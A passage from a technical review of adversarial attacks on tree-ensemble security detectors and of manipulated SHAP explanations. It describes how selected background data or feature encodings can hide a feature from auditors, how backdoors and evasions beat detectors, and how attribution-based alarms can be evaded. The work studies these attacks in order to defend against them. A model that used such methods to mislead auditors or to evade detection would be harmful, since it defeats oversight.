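The two models were equally robust, but XGBoost detected only about half as many of the new attacks. Unlike a modified attack, which stays close to the original, a new kind of attack can lie anywhere in the feature space. Both models probably caught the two denial-of-service families because the families resemble each other, and when one was held out, the other was still in the training data.

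Results also varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. The random forest detected 81% to 85% of the unknown port scans with two of the seeds and only 23% to 26% with the other three. Whether it detected a new type of attack therefore depended largely on which records were in the training sample.

Zaro's isolation forest, an anomaly detector that needs no examples of attacks, detected only 10.5% on average. Zaro also trained the tree models to distinguish the known families and to flag any record that they did not confidently recognise as harmless. This raised XGBoost's average to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's to 67.0%. The original models did better on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where the random forest averaged 83.3% and XGBoost averaged 71.0%, but each still missed most port scans, most web attacks, or both.

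### Robust on the test records but not beside them

A certificate of robustness applies to one record. The records in a test set are only a sample, and slightly different ones might be vulnerable. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues therefore introduced resilience in *Beyond Robustness*. It requires that no allowed attack can change the output for the record or for any other input in a chosen neighbourhood.

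Suppose that the attacker in the session tree example can change the duration by up to one minute but can't change the amount of data. A session of 9.2 minutes that sends 8.1 megabytes triggers an alert, and the attacker can't remove it, because a longer session that sends more than 8 megabytes still triggers one. The tree is robust on this session. But a session of 9.2 minutes and 7.9 megabytes could equally have been in the test set. It also triggers an alert, which the attacker can remove by extending the session to 10.1 minutes. If the neighbourhood includes differences of 0.2 in each feature, the tree is not resilient on the first session.

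Resilience adds little to robustness if the attacker can change every feature and if ε and the neighbourhood are both per-feature limits. For instance, resilience with ε = 0.2 and a neighbourhood of 0.1 is the same as robustness at ε = 0.3. Resilience becomes a separate requirement when the attacker is constrained, as in Zaro's study, because ordinary variation between records also affects the features that the attacker can't change.

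To verify resilience, Calzavara and colleagues first map all the inputs for which an attack could change the output, without using test data. Their algorithm sends boxes of inputs down the tree and records which inputs an attacker could push across each threshold, and at what cost. In the session tree, the vulnerable inputs are sessions that last between 9 and 11 minutes and have between 5 and 8 megabytes of data. The session with 8.1 megabytes lies outside this region, but its neighbourhood overlaps the region.

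For an ensemble, the algorithm starts with the vulnerable regions of all the individual trees. It splits them into smaller boxes and discards those in which the majority vote can't change. If it runs out of time, it counts the undecided boxes as vulnerable, so its estimate of resilience can be too low but never too high.

They tested the method on four public datasets, with an attacker who could change any one feature by a fixed amount. To check whether the estimates were too pessimistic, they created 100 variants of each test set by replacing every record with a random neighbour. The fourth column of the table shows the share of records for which the detector was robust on all 100 variants.

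| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Robustness | Robust on all sampled neighbours | Estimated resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless, one tree of depth 5 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.401 | 0.399 |
| Sensorless, nine trees | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Cod-RNA, one tree of depth 5 | 0.874 | 0.433 | 0.334 | 0.330 |
| Breast cancer, nine trees | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.933 | 0.889 |
| Diabetes, nine trees | 0.747 | 0.656 | 0.623 | 0.617 |

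The single tree for the Sensorless data classified every test record correctly and was robust on 93% of them, but it was estimated to be resilient on only about 40%. That estimate is close to the true figure, because random sampling found a vulnerable neighbour for nearly all the other records. The gap between robustness and resilience was much smaller with nine trees, and it almost disappeared when the researchers trained those trees to resist attacks, with robustness at 99.9% and estimated resilience at 99.3%.

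These ensembles are much smaller than those used in practice. On 20 processor threads, the analysis took seconds for nine trees but about 16 minutes for 17. The researchers also expect difficulties with data that have hundreds of features. Applying the method to Zaro's forest of 100 trees would probably require stopping it early and accepting a lower estimate.

### Certifying an explanation

All these methods certify the detector's output, but none certifies that a Shapley value or a ranking of features stays the same under every allowed change to the input. The intervals of Zhu and colleagues don't do this either, because they cover uncertainty in the training data.

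Chen and colleagues come closest, using their verification method in two ways that amount to simple explanations. In the first, they let one feature take any value and keep the others fixed. If the output can't change, that feature alone doesn't determine the output. In the second, they fix a set of features and let the others vary. If the output still can't change, the fixed features are enough to explain it. For the session of 9.2 minutes and 8.6 megabytes, the amount of data is enough to explain the alert, because the tree raises an alert above 8 megabytes whatever the duration.

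The first test can mislead an analyst when either of two features is enough to trigger an alert. The earlier detector, for example, flags payments above 1,000 euros or before 05:00. If a payment of 1,005 euros is made at 04:55, changing only the amount or only the time cannot remove the alert, so the test lists both features as unimportant even though together they are the whole reason for the alert.

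The faster bounds could probably be extended to Shapley values. Because TreeSHAP's attributions are constant between thresholds and add up across trees, a program could find the lowest and highest attribution that each tree can give a feature within the attacker's budget, then sum them. If one tree can contribute between 0.1 and 0.3 to the duration's attribution, and another between 0 and 0.2, the total must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. To certify that the duration stays at the top of the analyst's list, the program would have to bound the difference between the duration's attribution and every other feature's. The bounds might be too wide to be useful with hundreds of trees, since the attributions jump at more places than the outputs do.

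## Changing an explanation through its background data or feature encoding

Any limit on how far an attacker can change an attribution holds only if the explainer stays the same. But whoever runs the explainer chooses its background data and how its input features are encoded. Either choice can change the attributions an analyst sees without changing the detector, the flagged record or the alert.

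### Every attribution is a comparison

For interventional Shapley values, the expected output when only the features in S are known is

v(S) = (1/n) Σ f(x for the features in S, zᵢ for the others)

Here f is the detector, x is the flagged record, and z₁ to zₙ are the background records. The base value is therefore the detector's average score on the background records.

Since v is an average over the n background records, each feature's attribution is the mean of the n attributions it gets when x is compared with one background record at a time. If x and a background record have the same value for a feature, revealing that feature changes nothing, so its attribution in that comparison is zero.

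Changing the background data can change the explanation even for a linear model, where a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its background average. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) compares two backgrounds for one linear model, a record of zeros and 100 random records with values from 0 to 10, and gets very different attributions.

Suppose a hospital's detector gives a score of 0.40 to a daytime session at the patient's usual provider. A time before 06:00 and a different provider each add 0.20. If a nurse opens a record at 02:15 at another provider, the session scores 0.80, which is above the alert threshold of 0.70. The table shows two explanations of this alert, each computed with a different background of 100 real sessions.

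| | Background A | Background B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual provider, by day (score 0.40) | 60 | 60 |
| Usual provider, before 06:00 (score 0.60) | 30 | 10 |
| Other provider, by day (score 0.60) | 10 | 30 |
| Average score | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| **Attribution of the provider** | **0.18** | **0.14** |
| **Attribution of the hour** | **0.14** | **0.18** |

The provider gets an attribution of 0.20 in each comparison with a background session at the usual provider. Background A has 90 of these sessions and background B has 70. The hour gets 0.20 in each comparison with a daytime session, of which A has 70 and B has 90. The provider therefore has the larger average attribution with A, and the hour has the larger one with B, so a reviewer would first look for a referral with A but check the night rota with B.

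Both backgrounds contain 60 sessions that score 0.40 and 40 that score 0.60, so nobody could tell them apart by the detector's outputs, though the difference would be obvious from the hours.

### Choosing a background for a good reason

Neither background is wrong. A might come from a ward with many night shifts and B from a clinic with many referrals, and the nurse's session is unusual in a different way against each. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) argues that the background should match the user's question. For example, a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what separates them from similar applicants who got a loan, not from the average customer.

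To explain an alert, *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) picks background records that resemble the anomaly. One of the methods compared in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) uses the eight nearest training records. The explanation then leaves out features on which the anomaly matches these neighbours.

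Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, tested different background data on several models, including an isolation forest. They explained one fraudulent card payment, using either only normal payments or only fraudulent ones as background. The random forest and the boosted trees were more sensitive to this choice than a single decision tree. For the isolation forest, the list contained mostly the same features but in a different order. Because the test covered only one payment, it doesn't show how often such changes occur.

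### Selected backgrounds in fairness audits

In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) studied how a company could mislead an auditor who is checking whether a model relies directly on a sensitive feature such as gender or race. The company supplies the background data and can choose which real records to include.

The researchers ran 46 attacks on random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks. Selecting the records reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by a median of about 90% on the reoffending and bank marketing datasets. The median reduction was about 50% on the other two datasets, which covered incomes and crime rates, though the best result on these also reached 90%.

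The auditor compared the model's outputs for all the company's records with its outputs for the supplied sample. One test looked for the largest gap between the two distributions, and the other compared their averages. Neither could reliably detect the selection. The tests raised false alarms on 3.8% to 5.0% of honest samples, within the permitted 5%. They also detected an earlier method by Baniecki and Biecek, which altered the values in the background records and so produced unrealistic data.

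The hospital example shows how a selection can pass such tests, because they compare only outputs. The samples were also small. With 200 records in each, the first test rejects a sample only if the share of records below some output value differs between the two samples by at least about 16 percentage points. Comparing the supplied sample with all the outputs of a large dataset would lower this threshold to about 11 points.

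Comparing the features themselves would probably work better, but this auditor couldn't because the company kept most of its records private. Laberge and colleagues did not test that comparison.

The attack works only on interventional SHAP values, because path-dependent TreeSHAP has no background data to select. Path-dependent attributions do, however, depend on the order of the tests in the trees.

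### Splitting ages and merging categories

Developers routinely change how they represent a feature, for instance by grouping ages into ranges. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how this affects an explanation. They trained XGBoost on two sets of US census data from Virginia, one for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 (46,144 people, eight features) and the other for predicting public health insurance (25,524 people, 16 features).

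The researchers first retrained the model each time they changed the representation. When they grouped age into five or ten ranges, its rank in the income explanations moved by as many as 20 places for some people. Age could move that far with only eight features because the researchers gave each category, such as each occupation, its own yes-or-no column. Where age had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. These changes may reflect the retrained model using age less, as well as the new representation.

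In a second experiment, the researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to the explainer. They searched for age ranges that would lower age in the importance ranking, and they merged racial categories. In the insurance data, grouping White and Black people into one category and everyone else into another brought the importance of race close to zero.

For one person in the income data, dividing age into 12 equal ranges and replacing the person's age with the median of its range reduced the size of age's attribution from 0.99 to 0.37. Age fell from first to fifth place in the attribution ranking.

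In such a case, the explainer describes a slightly different record from the one the model scored. Suppose the hospital's explainer replaces every start time between midnight and 14:00 with 08:00, the median of that range, and every later one with 17:00. No session in the encoded data starts before 06:00, so the hour gets an attribution of zero. With background A, the base value is 0.42 and the provider's attribution is 0.18. These add up to 0.60, but the score that triggered the alert was 0.80.

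Hwang and colleagues used a coarser version of this check. They counted how often the attributions still added up to the original yes-or-no prediction:

| Change to the explainer's data | Income | Health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Age in two ranges | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| Age in seven ranges | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| White and Black merged, all others merged | 98.1% | 98.0% |

An auditor who compared only predictions would therefore find nothing wrong with most of the explanations. Comparing exact scores is stricter, because it also reveals changes too small to reverse a prediction. The auditor should also check the base value, since changing the background's encoding can alter it. In the hospital example, the base value fell from 0.48 to 0.42. Both checks require the original records, but the auditor in this study receives only processed ones.

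### Six attacks on security classifiers

Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, tried six published attacks on classifiers that detect phishing, network intrusions, malware and fraudulent online shops. The models were logistic regression, XGBoost and two neural networks. The explainers were SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a record, and integrated gradients works only for models with gradients.

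The attacks belong to three classes. Some hide the importance of a chosen feature, some force the model to produce an explanation the attacker has chosen, and backdoors make the model behave differently when it receives a certain kind of input. The only backdoor in the study was also used to hide a feature's importance.

| Attack | Aim | What the attacker changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling | Hide a feature | The model's outputs | With XGBoost on phishing data, the feature fell from second place to last |
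| Scaffolding | Hide a feature through a backdoor | The model | Worked on every dataset and model |
| Makrut | Hide a feature | The model | On intrusion data, the feature fell from first place to third |
| Biased sampling | Hide a feature | The background data | Clear effect with linear and neural-network explainers; the feature stayed stable with the tree explainer |
| Data poisoning | Force an explanation | The input | Rank correlation with the original explanation stayed at 0.92 or above |
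| Black-box attack | Force an explanation | The input | Succeeded for 8% of records in one dataset and none in the other three |

Attacks that changed the model hid the chosen feature, while attacks that changed only the input achieved almost nothing. Rajhans and Khawarey showed that altered inputs can change XGBoost's attributions, but steering those attributions towards a chosen list is evidently harder.

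The failures are weak evidence of safety, though. As with ZOO, a poor search can make a target look secure, and Mia and Pritom had to rebuild the black-box attack without its original code. Its inventors had reported a success rate of at least 97.5%. Mia and Pritom also ran it only against a neural network, so the results don't show how it would perform against trees.

The Makrut attack lowered the model's F1 from 0.82 to 0.77 on the intrusion data but left it about the same on the other datasets.

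Mia and Pritom's result for biased sampling is hard to reconcile with that of Laberge and colleagues, who found large effects on random forests and XGBoost. The two studies used different data, and Mia and Pritom limited the background to 100 records instead of 200. They call comparing outputs a reliable defence against biased sampling but report no results for it. Such comparisons failed in the earlier study.

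### What intruders and insiders control

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) distinguishes attackers by whether they can change the input, the dataset, the model or the entire system. An outside intruder usually controls only the input. A vendor may control everything else, and so may an employee who administers the detector and wants an alert about their own activity to look harmless.

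An intruder could still alter the background data if the operator refreshes it with recent, unchecked records. However, one record has little influence. In the hospital example, replacing one of the 100 background sessions changes an attribution by at most 0.002. A vendor has more influence because it can choose all 100 sessions.

The dependence on the background data applies fully to anomaly detection, because the formula holds for any detector. How easily someone could exploit it there is unknown. Laberge and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues, and Mia and Pritom all worked with supervised models, and none tested an isolation forest.

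A fairness auditor looks at one sensitive feature, known in advance, and averages over many people, while an analyst looks at one record at a time, and the important feature differs from alert to alert. A single background that misleads the analyst in every case should therefore be harder to find than one that misleads the auditor. Finding a separate background for each alert should be easier, and nobody would notice the changes if the operator kept no record of which background the explainer used.

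Isolation forests with many features may be particularly easy to manipulate in this way. In Ozechi's fraud data, importance was spread over almost all of the 376 features, so a small change in each attribution could change their ranking.

Encoding affects an isolation forest more directly. The forest picks columns at random, so a categorical feature encoded as 20 yes-or-no columns gets about 20 times as many tests as a numeric feature in one column. If a developer changes the encoding and retrains the forest, the scores change along with the explanations. Local-DIFFI and ExIFFI compute their attributions from these tests, so they depend on the encoding too.

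### A fixed background

Noppel says that defences against attacks on explanations are scarce, and Baniecki and Biecek list poisoned data among the threats that existing defences do not clearly address. The simplest measure is to fix the background data in advance and publish it, so that the operator can't choose a new set for each alert and others can reproduce the explanations.

A reproducible explanation can still be misleading. An auditor who recomputed the attributions in the study by Laberge and colleagues would have got the same misleading values, because the company had selected the background data before sharing it. It would help if the auditor drew the record numbers at random and the company had to supply exactly those records.

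A fixed background also goes out of date. *RelShap* (2026) argues that it hardly matters whether the background comes from the training data or the full data, as long as the two have similar distributions. Drift breaks that condition, so the operator should replace the background on a schedule and store the version used for each alert. For a security detector, it may be wiser to deposit the background with the auditor than to publish it, since publishing it would show intruders what normal behaviour looks like.

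### Repeating the explanation

Another defence is to explain the same alert with several random backgrounds. If sessions in the hospital occur in the proportions of background A, the hour would rank above the provider in fewer than 1 in 1,000 random samples of 100 sessions, so a vendor who presents that order probably did not draw the sample at random. With samples of 25 sessions, chance alone would produce that order about 3% of the time.

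Real attributions are often closer together than this. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) notes that the SHAP documentation suggests using 100 random records as the background, and finds that attributions and rankings fluctuate when the background is small. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on five kinds of model, including decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. They explained each record five times with 100 background records and compared the results in pairs.

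On a credit dataset with ten features, the top three features changed by more than a reference level in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method. The reference level came from randomly perturbed rankings. When change was measured by the overall size of the attribution changes, almost no comparison exceeded its reference level.

A tester should therefore compare the ranking of the attributions as well as their sizes. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which explains time-series models, uses ten backgrounds per record but measures only the overall similarity of the attributions, which can hide changes in their order.

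Stable results can also be misleading. Some users summarise the data by a few cluster centres, which makes the background nearly the same each time. For the decision tree on the credit data, the top three features from such a summary differed from those for the full training data by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples.

Repeating the explanation with different background samples also takes time. In tests by Psychoula and colleagues, a general-purpose SHAP explainer took 39 seconds to explain one payment flagged by an isolation forest when it used 600 background records, and 319 seconds when it used 4,000. TreeSHAP would be much faster. More importantly, the auditor has to draw the samples from the full data, because repeated samples from a background the vendor has already selected would all share its bias.

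### Comparing explainers

Baniecki and Biecek describe a defence that averages the results of several explainers, so that an attack on one has less effect. It worked for image classifiers. But when Mia and Pritom tried two other explainers against output shuffling, both relied on the same manipulated outputs as the first and also missed the hidden feature.

Explainers that use the same background data share its bias, so for a tree detector it would be more useful to compare interventional TreeSHAP with a method that needs no background data, such as ExIFFI for an isolation forest. Explainers often disagree even without manipulation, so a mismatch would be a reason to investigate, not proof of manipulation. Nobody appears to have tested this comparison against background data chosen to change the explanation.

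### Access to the raw features

With the original records, an auditor can recompute the score and check that the base value and the attributions add up to it. The auditor can also compare the features in the background with those in the full data, and repeat the explanation with a different encoding. In the hospital example, checking the sum would reveal the rounded start times, and comparing the features would reveal background B. Hwang and colleagues offer no technical defence against misleading encodings, but they recommend that audits cover how developers prepare the data.

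When a categorical feature is encoded as several columns, the auditor should add up their attributions before ranking the features. Otherwise, an important feature can drop out of the top five because its importance is divided among its columns.

None of this is enough if the auditor can only query the model on the vendor's server, because the vendor could explain a more innocuous model than the one that makes the decisions. Baniecki and Biecek cite experiments in which detecting this took an impractically large number of queries. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the detector to run independently, and should check that the copy reproduces the scores of past alerts.

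## Using explanations to recognise manipulated inputs

Attacks often change attributions, so a defender might use the attributions themselves as an alarm. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A manipulated input gets its output through features that normal inputs rarely depend on.
2. Its attributions therefore look unusual.
3. A second detector, which knows what normal attributions look like, can flag it without raising too many false alarms.

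The attribution changes that Rajhans and Khawarey measured under attack support this only indirectly, because they compared each altered record with its original, whereas an operator sees only the altered record. If a nurse disguises a session at 02:15 as one at 10:00, the hour's attribution changes a lot, but its new value is normal for a daytime session. The alarm works only if the altered record's attributions are unusual compared with those of other records.

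### Results on neural networks

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) reported that hiding a few features with high attributions changed the output for attacked images but not for natural ones. *ML-LOO* (2019) used the spread of an image's attributions to detect attacks.

Later that year, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) introduced SHAP signatures in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*. They computed Shapley values for the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer, which gave 640 values per image in one of their two tests, and trained a second network to tell natural images from attacked ones using these values. The second network's AUROC was about 0.97, even for kinds of attack missing from its training data.

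Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, applied the idea to tabular data. They trained an autoencoder on the attributions of unaltered traffic and flagged records that it reconstructed poorly. This method caught 99.0% to 100% of the altered records at a false-positive rate of 0.45%. The model under attack was again a neural network, and all three attacks used its gradient. Under attack, the time between packets rose from 33rd to second or fourth in importance among 39 features. A shift that large suggests that the attacks changed the traffic conspicuously, so a check of the raw values might also have caught them.

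### Explanations often miss the altered features

Amich and Eshete often found only a weak match between altered features and explanations, which casts doubt on the first step. In their malware tests, the match was strong for 95% of the evasive files with LightGBM but for only 36% with a random forest. The data probably matter more than the model. LightGBM used properties of the file itself, and a neural network trained on the same data had a strong match for 97% of the evasive files. The random forest used records of how the program behaved when it ran, and the match was strong for 35% with a neural network trained on those records.

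In the random forest, 61% of the individual changes moved the output in the wrong direction for the attacker. The evasions still succeeded, but their explanations would have drawn attention to other features.

### The main test on tree ensembles

In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) tested the second step on four kinds of tree ensemble and three datasets. The datasets covered 4,971 Twitter users labelled hateful or not, 83,978 intensive-care patients who survived or died, and 54,825 video broadcasts in high or low resolution.

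The experiments used seven attacks. Two of them, HopSkipJump and the boundary attack, query the target model many times. The boundary attack starts from a record with the desired label and moves it towards the original. The other five are transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a neural network on similar data, alters a record until that network misclassifies it, and then submits the record to the target once. These five differ in how they choose the features to change.

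For each class and feature, Itzhakev and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest SHAP values in the unaltered training data. They counted an altered record as anomalous if at least one of its SHAP values fell outside that feature's range for the class the model now assigned to the record. The table shows the share of successful attacks that this rule detected.

| Data | Target | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | Five transfer attacks |
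|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Gradient boosting | 29.0% | 19.4% | 1.8% to 10.8% |
| Intensive care | LightGBM | 4.1% | 3.9% | 2.4% to 22.3% |
| Intensive care | XGBoost | 3.5% | 6.0% | 3.3% to 6.5% |
| Intensive care | Random forest | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% to 4.0% |
| Twitter | Gradient boosting | 100.0% | 96.7% | 25.6% to 100.0% |
| Twitter | LightGBM | 58.2% | 78.0% | 40.5% to 79.7% |
| Twitter | XGBoost | 26.4% | 67.6% | 22.0% to 92.1% |
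| Twitter | Random forest | 63.2% | 30.8% | 50.0% to 100.0% |
| Video | Gradient boosting | 5.3% | 9.4% | 0.4% to 90.3% |
| Video | LightGBM | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.6% to 3.4% |
| Video | XGBoost | 38.9% | 25.2% | 0.4% to 31.5% |
| Video | Random forest | 66.6% | 87.6% | 0.0% to 79.0% |

On the intensive-care data, most rates were below 7%, so most evasions had attributions within the normal range. One reason may be that the attacker could change only 45 of the 74 features. Also, the rule flags extreme attributions, and an attack that stops just past the decision boundary can succeed without them.

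The high rates on the Twitter data are less impressive than they look, because the normal ranges there come from few records. A new value falls outside the range of n earlier values from the same distribution with probability 2/(n + 1). The training data contained about 400 hateful users with 115 features each, so an unaltered record in that class could have almost 0.6 out-of-range attributions on average. Two of the transfer attacks on XGBoost averaged only 0.3 per record across both classes. The same calculation gives about 0.025 for intensive-care patients who died and 0.003 for those who survived. Tree attributions often repeat the same values, which would lower all three estimates. Itzhakev and colleagues report false-positive rates for their other detectors but not alongside these results for the SHAP rule.

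They also compared the rule with a version that uses one range for both classes. Separate ranges usually caught more manipulated inputs, for example 29.0% instead of 8.4% for the boundary attack on gradient boosting in the intensive-care data. Separate ranges caught fewer in nine of the 84 comparisons, none of which involves the intensive-care data. Catching fewer should be impossible, because a value outside the range for all records is also outside the range for each class.

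Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, had already tried the *ML-LOO* signal on XGBoost and random forests. They set each feature to zero in turn and measured how much the changes in the output varied. With XGBoost, this generally detected the smallest possible evasions but worked less well for larger ones. With random forests, it failed badly on several datasets.

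None of these studies tested the defence on an isolation forest, where explanations could give an even weaker signal of manipulation. A record that evades the forest has long paths in most trees, so its Local-DIFFI attributions are close to zero, like those of the 300-euro payment in the toy forest and of any ordinary payment.

### 345 false alarms for each true one

Suppose one input in 10,000 is manipulated and the alarm detects 29% of manipulated inputs, the best rate on the intensive-care data. Assume also a false-positive rate of 1%. Among a million inputs, the alarm would detect 29 of the 100 manipulated ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the rest, or about 345 false alarms for each true one. If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, finding one manipulated input would take almost 29 hours on average.

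| Manipulated inputs caught | False-positive rate | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1% | 345 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 |
| 99% | 0.45% | 45 |
| 29% | 0.003% | 1 |

Even with a perfect detection rate, there would be 100 false alarms for every true one, so lowering the false-positive rate helps much more than raising the detection rate. The figures in the third row are close to those of Sharma and colleagues' autoencoder, which looked nearly flawless on a test set where half the records were altered.

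The alarm also needs explanations for inputs that the main detector classifies as normal, because these include the successful evasions. At the speeds Tolay measured, explaining a million records would take about five minutes for XGBoost but 39 hours for the random forest.

### Combining the alarm with other signals

Itzhakev and colleagues reply that attributions can complement a check of the raw feature values. They trained an isolation forest on the unaltered records of each class. On the intensive-care data, it caught 95% to 97% of the boundary attack's records at a false-positive rate of 3% to 4%, far more than the SHAP rule caught. But on the video data, the SHAP rule caught 90.3% of the records from one transfer attack on gradient boosting, while the isolation forest caught almost none of them.

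Combining the two signals so that either can raise an alarm catches more attacks, but it also combines most of their false alarms. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms. In the example above, suppose the isolation forest catches 95% of the manipulated inputs at a false-positive rate of 3%. If the two signals were independent, requiring both would catch 27.6% of the manipulated inputs at a false-positive rate of 0.03%, or about 11 false alarms per true one. But unusual records tend to have unusual attributions too. If the isolation forest also flagged half of the normal inputs that the SHAP rule flags, there would be about 181 false alarms per true one.

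Requiring both signals to flag a record also misses attacks that only one of them detects. On the intensive-care data, the isolation forest detected only 20% to 30% of the records HopSkipJump generated, so requiring both signals might catch about 5% of those aimed at gradient boosting.

Another option is to check only inputs near the alert threshold. If these made up 1% of all inputs and included every evasion, one in 100 of them would be manipulated, and the same alarm would raise only 3.4 false alarms per true one. But an attacker can push an input further past the threshold. On one of Devos and colleagues' datasets, the models were more confident about evasions five times the usual size than about normal records.

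### Alarms based on leaves and regions

Devos and colleagues propose OC-score, which uses the leaves a record reaches instead of its attributions. Among training records with the same predicted label, it finds the one that shares the most leaves with the new record, then counts the trees in which the two reach different leaves. In a forest of 100 trees, a record that shares 60 leaves with its closest match scores 40. A high score suggests manipulation, because an attack has to combine leaves that rarely occur together. Adding up attributions across trees loses much of this information.

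OC-score consistently outperformed the *ML-LOO* signal, and it remained effective when the changes were two or five times as large as the typical smallest evasion. It took less than a millisecond per record. Isolation forests trained on the raw features mostly did poorly in this test, probably because the evasions in it were much smaller than those of the boundary attack.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2024), in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, present Iceman, which works out in advance where evasions are likely to land. It uses the kind of exact verification that can certify an alert, but for a different purpose:

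1. Before deployment, a verification program takes each correctly classified training or validation record and examines every change within the attacker's budget. It divides these changes into boxes until all inputs in a box get the same label, and saves the boxes with the wrong label.
2. In operation, Iceman measures how far each new record is from the saved regions, giving more weight to important features. If the record is close enough, Iceman treats it as manipulated and reverses the detector's label.

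The session tree from the section on exact search raises an alert for a session of 9.2 minutes and 8.6 megabytes. If an attacker can change each feature by up to 1, the saved box runs from 10 to 10.2 minutes and from 7.6 to 8 megabytes. Iceman would flag a new session of 10.1 minutes and 7.8 megabytes, although the tree classifies it as normal. But an honest user could produce the same session, so checking the record alone could not show whether it was manipulated.

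Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested Iceman on two datasets of network traffic and two of messages sent inside cars. After its corrections, 98% to 100% of the labels were right. OC-score reached 97% and 98% on two of the datasets but only 50% and 56% on the other two. Iceman was 5 to 115 times faster than OC-score, after a one-off preparation that took 33 to 155 minutes per dataset.

These results come from favourable conditions. Half of the test records were manipulated, and the researchers chose the alarm thresholds that worked best in their experiments. The manipulations also had the same size limits as the saved regions, between 0.01% and 0.5% of each feature's range, so the tests don't show what happens when an attacker makes larger changes. On one dataset, almost all the altered records appear to have been harmless traffic changed to cause false alarms, rather than attacks changed to avoid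 detection.

The false-positive rates were 0%, 4%, 2% and 0%. If one input in 10,000 were manipulated, a rate of 2% would mean about 200 false alarms for each true alarm. Even a rate that rounds to 0% could be almost 0.5%, which would mean about 50.

### Attackers who know about the alarm

An attacker who knows about the SHAP rule may only need to switch attacks to evade it. On the video data, the rule caught 90.3% of the successful evasions when a transfer attack on gradient boosting chose features by their importance in an XGBoost model, but only 0.4% when the attack chose features at random. Both versions fooled the target in roughly half of all attempts.

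A more determined attacker can search for inputs that fool both the model and the alarm. *PASA* (2024) detects attacked images by how sensitive their outputs and attributions are. An attack aimed at both the classifier and this alarm fooled the classifier every time and reduced the alarm's AUROC to 0.69. Fooling the classifier and keeping attributions natural conflict to some extent, since with one explainer the attacked image's attributions overlapped with those of the natural image by only 43%. But *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that changed outputs while keeping explanations close to the originals.

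An attacker who has a copy of the tree ensemble and knows the normal ranges of its SHAP values could discard any candidate input with a value outside those ranges. Neither Itzhakev and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to the alarm, and Fidel and colleagues left this to future work. Their detection rates would therefore likely be lower against an informed attacker.

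*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a guarantee for ensembles in which each member uses only a random group of the features. To change the majority vote, an attacker has to change the votes of members whose groups include an altered feature, which raises the importance of the altered features. If the attacker alters at most a given number of features, the method can prove that at least some of them appear among the most important ones in the explanation. Ordinary random forests don't qualify because each tree can use any feature. The guarantee also covers only what the explanation lists, so an analyst still needs a reason to look at that input.
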